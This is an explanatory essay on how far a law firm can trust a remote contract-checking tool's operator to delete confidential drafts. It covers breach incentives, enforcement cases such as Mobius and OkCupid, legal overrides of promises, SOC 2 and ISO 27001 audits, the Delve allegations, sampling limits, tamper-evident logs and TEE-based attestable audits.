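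Suppose a large operator makes a monthly profit of $2 million and has a 99.5% chance of surviving each month. It can expect another 199 months of profit, or $398 million. A small operator with a monthly profit of $5,000 and an 80% chance of surviving each month can expect another four months, or $20,000. Suppose also that a proven breach would cost the large operator a tenth of its future business and the small one all of it.

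| What the operator stands to lose | Total loss | Expected loss at 5% | Expected loss at 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The capped damages alone | $12,000 | $600 | $12 |
| Damages and business, small operator | $32,000 | $1,600 | $32 |
| Damages and business, large operator | About $39.8 million | About $2 million | About $40,000 |

The reply holds for the large operator as long as the chance of proof is reasonably high. Selling one draft for $50,000 would lose money on average if that chance were 5%, but would be profitable if it were 0.1%. Customers may leave on suspicion alone, so the chance of losing business is probably higher than the chance of losing in court. But a large operator that trains a model on a million documents may gain far more than $50,000.

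For the short-lived operator, reputation adds only $1,000 to the expected loss. The operator can also close down and reappear under another name. Even a previously reliable operator has less to lose as it runs out of money, and the firm may not know this is happening.

The threat of prison or dismissal may deter an employee from selling a draft, but the contract's liability cap hardly affects that decision, because the employer pays the damages. The same would be true of a technician at a cloud host.

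### How broken promises came to light

The real case closest to the contract checker's involves Mobius Solutions, which ran personalized advertising campaigns for the music service Deezer as its data processor. According to *Data breach*, a summary by the European Data Protection Board, Mobius kept data on more than 46 million Deezer users after the contract ended, although it was required to delete all of it. In November 2022, Deezer notified CNIL, the French data protection authority, that users' data had appeared on the dark web.

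Mobius said three employees had copied the data without its knowledge. CNIL's *Data breach* explains that the authority held the company responsible anyway and fined it €1 million, based partly on its turnover. GRC Report's *CNIL Fines Mobius Solutions €1 Million Over Deezer Data Breach* adds that Mobius had used the data to improve its own services. The fine came in December 2025, about three years after the data surfaced. It amounts to roughly two cents for each user whose data Mobius kept, and none of it compensates Deezer or its users.

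The dating service OkCupid took much longer to face consequences. In September 2014, it gave nearly three million users' photos, with location and other data, to Clarifai, a facial-recognition company in which its founders had invested. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that this broke OkCupid's privacy policy and that OkCupid and its affiliate Match then concealed the transfer. According to PPC Land's account of the complaint, OkCupid told users who asked that any suggestion it had released their information to Clarifai was false.

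The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* traces the investigation to a 2019 New York Times article. The FTC announced a settlement in March 2026, more than 11 years after the transfer. The companies neither admitted nor denied the allegations, and they paid no fine because the FTC cannot impose one for a first violation of this type. Clarifai certified in April 2026 that it had deleted the photos, and said it had also deleted the models trained on them.

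In January 2026, the FTC finalized an order against General Motors over allegations that it had sold drivers' precise locations and driving behavior without their consent. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit notes that consumer complaints, media coverage and private lawsuits had raised concerns well before the FTC acted. Drivers had some chance of noticing the sales because the data reached consumer reporting agencies that insurers use.

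| Company | What exposed the practice | Time until the regulator's decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mobius | Stolen data on the dark web | About 3 years from the discovery |
| OkCupid | A newspaper article | About 11½ years from the transfer, 7 from the article |
| General Motors | Complaints, media coverage and lawsuits | 1 year from the FTC's announcement of its complaint |

In each case, the data or news of it had already reached outsiders. Such a table leaves out breaches that nobody discovers, so it can't be used to estimate p and probably makes discovery look faster and more common than it is.

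Outsiders' ability to detect data sharing depends on where it takes place. In a pending case filed in July 2026, the FTC accuses the telehealth company Hims & Hers of sharing health information with advertising platforms despite its privacy claims. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes two methods in the complaint: tracking pixels and Meta's Conversions API. The pixels run in the visitor's browser, where a researcher can watch them contact other companies, while the API sends data from the company's own server, where no visitor can see it. A remote tool server that shared drafts would also send them from the server, out of users' sight.

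### What overrides a promise

A court order can prevent an operator from deleting data as promised, even if the operator wants to. In May 2025, a US magistrate judge hearing a copyright case brought by The New York Times and others ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered chats that users had deleted themselves, which OpenAI normally erased within 30 days. The duty to preserve new logs ended on September 26, 2025, but the logs already saved remained available for the case.

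The order didn't affect business customers with zero-retention agreements, because OpenAI stored no logs for them. For the law firm, a contract checker whose operator promises never to store drafts is therefore safer than one whose operator promises to delete them after 30 days, provided the first operator keeps its promise.

A litigant, such as a rival bidder in a lawsuit over the merger, could also demand the draft directly from the operator. OpenAI's *Terms & policies* list a procedure for obtaining user data in civil cases. Privacy policies usually allow for such demands, and PPC Land notes that OkCupid's policy had an exception for court orders and subpoenas.

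US law can also require a provider to give the government data that it stores in another country, and a court can forbid the provider to tell the customer. Article 28 requires a processor to tell the controller before it follows a legal requirement that conflicts with the controller's instructions, unless that law prohibits the notice on important grounds of public interest. So the firm might never learn that an authority had read the draft.

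Insolvency weakens both the promise and the remedy for breaking it. The stored data becomes something the insolvent company can sell, and the firm's claim for damages joins those of other creditors, who may recover only a small fraction of what they are owed. When the genetic-testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, a US court approved the sale of its business, including customers' genetic data, for $305 million. The buyer, a nonprofit led by the company's co-founder, agreed to honor the existing privacy policy. US bankruptcy law restricts sales of personal information that would break a privacy policy, but only if individuals provided the information for personal or household purposes, so a law firm's merger draft would not be covered.

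A financially healthy operator may also change owners. OpenAI's developer terms require an operator to get OpenAI's consent before transferring the agreement, including through a change of control. The law firm has no right to consent to a transfer unless its own contract gives it one.

A company's new owners may try to get out of its existing obligations. In 2022, the FTC ordered Twitter to report regularly on its handling of user data. X Corp., Twitter's successor, asked the FTC in May 2026 to set aside or modify that order (Budington, 2026, *EFF and Allies*). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that a new name should not release a company from its duties.

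Finally, the terms may change. Anthropic can modify its directory terms without prior notice, and OpenAI's material changes to its developer terms generally take effect 15 days after it announces them. An operator's click-through terms may allow similar changes, while a negotiated contract usually requires both parties to agree to any change. If the contract checker's operator extended its retention period from 30 days to two years, an agent that never checked the terms again would keep sending drafts.

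## What an audit guarantees

An operator's promise to delete drafts after 30 days is easier to trust if somebody has checked the deletions. The law firm can't check them from outside, but an auditor can get access to the operator's systems, records and staff. In an audit, an independent examiner gathers evidence, compares it with stated criteria and gives an opinion. A negotiated contract may let the firm do its own audit. A small operator with hundreds of customers is more likely to hand over a report it has already paid an accountant to write.

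Testing, monitoring and certification are different activities, although vendors often mention them together with audits. Testing means running a system to see what it does, for example by sending the contract checker an agreement with a known error. Monitoring means watching a system continuously, perhaps with software that raises an alert whenever an employee opens a customer's file. Certification means that an organization declares, usually after an audit, that a company meets a standard. An auditor can use test results and monitoring records as evidence, and can also interview engineers and inspect backups.

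### How a SOC 2 examination works

Software companies that sell to American businesses usually offer a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2) report. Only a licensed certified public accountant (CPA) may sign the report, and the accountants' professional body, the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), writes the criteria. The accountant examines the company's controls, the measures it takes to manage risks, such as a monthly review of who can open customers' files.

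1. **Scope.** The operator's management chooses the system, the period and the categories to examine. There are five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy.
2. **Description.** Management describes the system and its controls, and states in writing that the description is accurate.
3. **Design.** The auditor judges whether these controls would meet the criteria if everyone followed them.
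4. **Tests.** The auditor checks whether people did follow them, often by sampling. For a deletion rule, this could mean picking 25 old drafts and looking for them in the operator's database.
5. **Opinion.** The auditor gives an overall opinion and lists the tests and any failures.

The choice of categories matters a great deal to the law firm because only confidentiality covers the disposal of secret documents. An auditor who examined only security and availability may not have looked at the deletion of drafts. Each added category makes the report more expensive, and Crowe's *Upgrading and refining your SOC 2 report* advises companies to look for a matching benefit, such as new business. An operator may therefore leave confidentiality out until customers ask for it.

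A clean opinion means the auditor found no serious departure from the criteria. The auditor may still have found a few failures and judged the controls good enough as a whole, so the firm should read the test results too.

In Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*, AICPA vice president Amy Pawlicki describes SOC 2 as an examination with the same level of assurance as an audit of financial statements, and stresses that it is not a certification. She objects to "SOC certification" badges because two companies with the same badge may have had very different examinations. But many users see only the badge. The full report is only for parties that know enough about the system to understand it, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*. A large law firm can ask for a copy, but a consumer checking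 a rental agreement probably won't get one.

### Type I, Type II and ISO 27001

A SOC 2 Type I report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type II report also covers how well they worked over a period, which KirkpatrickPrice's *What is a SOC 2 Audit?* puts at six months or more.

ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. It covers how a company identifies its risks, chooses controls and checks that they work. An auditor from a certification body reviews the company's documents and then checks whether staff follow them. The standard lists 93 possible controls, and the company has to justify any that it leaves out.

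| | SOC 2 Type I | SOC 2 Type II | ISO 27001 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time covered | One date | A past period | Three years, with a smaller audit each year |
| Who signs | A licensed CPA | A licensed CPA | A certification body |
| What the customer gets | A system description and an opinion | The same, plus each test and its result | A short certificate that names the scope |
| What it means for deletion | A suitable rule was in place on that date | The rule worked in the cases the auditor tested | The company has a process for choosing and reviewing such rules |

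A Type II report is the most useful of these to the law firm because it contains evidence of what the operator did. An operator could pass a Type I examination with a new deletion program and switch it off a week later.

### A clean report on the contract checker

Suppose the contract checker's operator has a clean Type II report that includes confidentiality and covers January to June 2026. The firm's agent sends the merger draft on October 5, after the period the report covers.

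The firm can be reasonably confident that the described controls worked during those six months. Those controls might be that only two engineers could open drafts, a manager reviewed their access every month, and a program deleted old drafts every night. But the merger draft did not exist in June, so the auditor can't have checked what happened to it. Even a draft from March could have leaked without breaking any of these controls if, say, one of the engineers photographed the screen.

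The operator may also have changed its code many times since June. A SOC 2 auditor typically examines how a company approves changes rather than reading every line of code, and nothing in the report ties the auditor's opinion to the program now running. Operators often cover the months since the last audit with a "bridge letter", which states that nothing important has changed. The operator signs this letter, not the auditor, so it adds a promise but no independent evidence.

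The audit may not cover the language model company that receives the drafts. The operator can choose the inclusive method, in which the auditor also tests the supplier's controls, or the carve-out method, which leaves them out. Schneider Downs' *How subservice organizations are presented in SOC reports* explains that under a carve-out, the auditor assesses only how the operator monitors its supplier. The firm would then need separate reports on the language model company and any company that supplies it.

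The current SOC 2 criteria date from 2017, before tools like the contract checker existed. In October 2026 the AICPA proposed a revision that would direct auditors' attention to issues including prompt manipulation, model monitoring and the management of training data. The new criteria would apply to examinations starting on or after December 31, 2027 (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). A companion proposal covers how companies describe their systems (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*). Until auditors use the new criteria, the firm should check for itself whether the operator's description mentions training on customers' drafts.

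The AICPA is also developing an assurance certification for AI systems and agents with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The certification is in a pilot phase, and the Journal of Accountancy expects a full launch in early 2027.

### Where an auditor can look

An auditor can check things that remote attestation can't. An attestation report identifies the program on one machine, but drafts can also end up in backups, in a test database or on a support engineer's laptop. The auditor can restore a backup to see how old its contents are, compare a list of former employees with the accounts that still work, and ask an engineer to show how they would retrieve a customer's draft.

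In the Mobius case, an auditor who chose a few expired contracts and searched for those customers' data might well have found the Deezer users' records before they reached the dark web. A hardware report on the program that ran the advertising campaigns would probably not have revealed old copies of the data elsewhere.

Audits also work for tools that can't run under confinement, such as e-mail and shared databases, because an auditor can still check which employees can read the data.

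A clean report is stronger evidence against unreliable deletion than against deliberate copying, as a calculation with made-up numbers illustrates. Suppose that 30% of operators like this one delete drafts unreliably, and that auditors give a clean report to 95% of the reliable operators but only 30% of the unreliable ones. A clean report should then lower the firm's estimate of unreliable deletion from 30% to about 12%. Now suppose that 10% of operators copy drafts on purpose, and that 90% of them hide it well enough to get a clean report, compared with 95% of operators who don't copy drafts. A clean report should then lower the firm's estimate of deliberate copying only from 10% to 9.5%.

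The firm can rely on a report only if the auditor is independent, the scope covers the firm's concerns, the samples are representative and nobody hides evidence.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The operator usually chooses and pays its own auditor, who may hesitate to disappoint a client. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired their own pollution auditors, suggests that this arrangement can greatly affect what auditors report. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked part of their work. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013) reports that these auditors were about 80% less likely to state falsely that a factory met the pollution limit. The factories then reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so the improvement cannot be attributed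 to payment alone. Rechecking is also harder for a tool server, because a deleted file is harder to check again than smoke from a chimney.

In SOC 2, software vendors are an additional intermediary. Dozens sell tools that collect evidence for an examination, and some also introduce their customers to auditors. The tools can save work by letting an auditor take records directly from a client's systems instead of asking for screenshots. But Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* warns that an auditor's independence may suffer if most of its clients come from one vendor, or if the vendor sets the deadline or the examination fee. Pawlicki told the journal that the biggest problem is vendors allegedly promising clean opinions and writing boilerplate reports for a CPA to sign without doing any work. She also said most examinations are sound, though she gave no figures.

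### The allegations against Delve

In March 2026, an anonymous former client of Delve, a start-up that helps companies prepare for audits, accused it of selling fake compliance. The client, writing as DeepDelver (2026) in *Delve*, alleged that the company gave customers invented board minutes and wrote auditors' conclusions before any independent review. According to DeepDelver, more than 99% of Delve's clients over six months had used one of two audit firms. DeepDelver's own quote for a SOC 2 report had fallen from $15,000 to $6,000, with ISO 27001 and a security test included.

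The allegations draw on leaked reports. In *Too sassy for compliance*, jcmunera summarizes DeepDelver's analysis of 494 SOC 2 reports, which found that 99.8% of the content was similar. The reports allegedly shared grammatical errors and apparently random keystrokes such as "sdf" in the test values.

Delve's founders denied the allegations on April 3 and called them a smear campaign based on fabricated claims and data taken out of context, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). Inc.'s *The Delve scandal* reports that Delve attributed the similarities to standard industry templates. But TechDaily's *Controversy Surrounds Compliance Startup Delve* reports that one founder apologized, saying the company had grown too fast and fallen short of its own standard. It also reports that Delve offered its active customers free new audits and said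 it was removing audit firms that didn't meet its standards.

These remain allegations, and the apology does not admit fraud. Templates could plausibly explain similar policies and system descriptions, since many small software companies work in similar ways, but they are a weaker explanation for similar test results. In Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, the AICPA says that examinations do not meet professional standards if their risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical because nobody adapted them to the client.

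Other accountants are supposed to catch auditors who cut corners. According to AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025), firms in its program must have a peer review once every three years. In May 2026 the AICPA warned reviewers that reading a single SOC 2 file is often not enough. If they see warning signs, such as implausibly short timelines, they may need to compare about five examinations by different partners. This is a sensible way to find copied reports, but some vendors hint in their marketing at thousands of reports a year, so many could be issued between reviews.

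The law firm can look for some of the same signs by checking the CPA's license and peer review, and whether the tests fit a contract checker. It should be wary if the auditor mostly asked managers whether controls worked, without checking records. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that rely on flawed certifications may be liable, so a firm that accepts a certification without question could be liable to its own client.

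### Samples and hidden copies

Checking a random sample usually catches frequent failures, but even a diligent auditor can miss rare ones. Suppose the operator should have deleted 10,000 drafts and the auditor checks 25 at random. If deletion failed for one draft in ten, the chance that the auditor finds no failures is 0.9²⁵, about 7%. If it failed for one in a hundred, the chance is 0.99²⁵, about 78%.

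The audit is much worse at finding theft. If an employee kept copies of the five most valuable drafts, the sample would include at least one of them only about 1.2% of the time. Even then, the auditor would look for that draft in the operator's database, correctly find that it was gone, and miss the copy on the employee's laptop.

Random sampling also requires a complete list to sample from, and the operator usually supplies the list. If the operator left a second database out of the system description, none of its contents could appear in the sample. An auditor can check the description against outside records, such as the cloud host's invoices, which might show storage that the operator didn't mention. But an operator hiding copies could keep them with another host and withhold that host's invoices.

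### When weaker companies seek certificates

A certificate that is easy to get can even be a bad sign. Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009) compared websites using safety ratings based on tests for spam and harmful downloads. Of the sites with a privacy seal from TRUSTe, then the best-known issuer, 5.4% were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the other sites in the sample. Adverse selection means that riskier companies are more eager to take part. Dubious sites had more to gain from a seal than sites people already trusted, and TRUSTe did little to keep the dubious ones out.

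Edelman also found that sites with a seal from BBBOnline, which had somewhat stricter rules, were slightly more trustworthy than others. This suggests the problem was lax checking, not certification in general. The FTC later alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of the yearly rechecks it had promised.

Edelman's data is about 20 years old, and a licensed accountant's examination should be much harder to pass than TRUSTe's. But a cheap report from an accountant who did no testing would create the same incentives. Many business customers also insist on a SOC 2 report, so both careful and careless operators will try to get one.

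Figures that support certification have a selection problem too. The British government reports that organizations with the controls required by Cyber Essentials, its basic security scheme, make 92% fewer insurance claims. The controls, such as prompt software updates, probably account for part of the difference, but organizations that already take security seriously may be more likely to adopt them. The figure is also weak evidence of whether operators misuse their own customers' data, since that would not normally lead to an insurance claim.

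### Logs that expose later changes

Auditors rely heavily on logs, which the operator could edit before the audit. A tamper-evident log makes such edits detectable with a running hash like the one that measures a server as it loads. Each entry eᵢ gets a fingerprint hᵢ:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

A toy version uses numbers small enough to check by hand. Each type of event has a code. To get the next fingerprint, the logging program multiplies the previous one by 7, adds the code and keeps the remainder after dividing by 101. The starting value is 1.

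| Event | Code | Calculation | Fingerprint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Draft received | 12 | 7 × 1 + 12 = 19 | 19 |
| Engineer opened the draft | 45 | 7 × 19 + 45 = 178 | 77 |
| Draft deleted | 30 | 7 × 77 + 30 = 569 | 64 |

That evening, the operator sends the last fingerprint, 64, to the law firm. A month later, to hide the engineer's visit, the operator changes that entry to "automatic backup", which has code 50. This changes the second fingerprint to 82 and the last one to 99. If the operator deletes the entry instead, the last fingerprint is 62. In both cases, an auditor who recalculates the chain and compares the last fingerprint with the firm's number will find that they differ.

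The operator could easily find a code that leads back to 64 in the toy version, but nobody knows a practical way to do this with a real hash function. The firm or another outsider must still keep a copy of the last fingerprint, because otherwise the operator could rewrite the log and replace every fingerprint in it. The operator can also change any entry added since it last sent a fingerprint, so it should send one every few minutes.

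But if the operator's software never recorded the engineer's visit, the log would go straight from 19 to 62, the operator would send 62 that evening, and every later check would succeed. The chain also can't show whether an entry was true when the operator wrote it. Even if the log contains "draft deleted", the operator may still have the draft.

Tamper-evident logs are most useful when the motive to hide something arises after the event has been logged. An intruder who breaks in on Tuesday can't erase Monday's entries without detection, and neither can a manager who learns of a lawsuit. The logs are much less useful against an operator that planned from the start to copy drafts, because it can leave the copying out of the log.

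### Audits inside a TEE

A program inside a TEE can make omissions from the log harder. If the hardware is sound and the attested code writes an entry for every draft it processes, the operator can't stop the entries without changing the program's measurement. The log still won't include anything that happens outside that program.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) applies this idea to a public agency that uses a language model to help score grant applications. The agency wants to keep its model and scoring rules secret so that applicants can't tailor their proposals to them. For each application, the TEE signs a dated record linking the result to hashes of the submitted file and the text given to the model, and to measurements of the model and rules. An appeals board could then check whether officials had swapped the model or changed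 a score afterwards. Bicakci notes that the record does not prove the evaluation was fair or scientifically correct.

The audit can also run in a TEE. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes this for AI safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. The TEE runs the tests and signs the results, so users can verify them without seeing the model or any confidential test data. Jin and colleagues describe the approach as a way to prove that the model a user is talking to has passed an audit.

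An operator and an auditor could adapt the method to the contract checker:

1. They agree on a test program and check its measurement.
2. The operator loads its secret code into the TEE, and the auditor loads secret test documents.
3. The program runs the tests and computes the measurement that the contract checker should have when it runs on a server.
4. The hardware signs the results together with this measurement.
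5. The agent's software sends drafts only to a server whose own attestation report shows the same measurement.

This would strengthen the premise that the auditor is independent, because neither side could change the results or invent a test that never ran. Bicakci goes further and writes that attestable audits remove the need to trust the auditor's staff and infrastructure. That is true of running the tests, but an auditor who wanted to please the operator could still choose easy ones.

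The method would also tie the audit to the code now running, which an ordinary SOC 2 report doesn't do. The operator would need a new audit after each update, but an automated audit could be quick.

The tests could still miss a checker that copies selectively, just as planted drafts can. The test program could search the code for outgoing connections instead, but the auditor would have to know what to look for. *Attestable Audits* acknowledges that the method depends on trustworthy hardware makers, and an operator that owned the machine might be able to forge the signed results. A human auditor would still have to examine the operator's backups and employees' laptops, which are outside the TEE.
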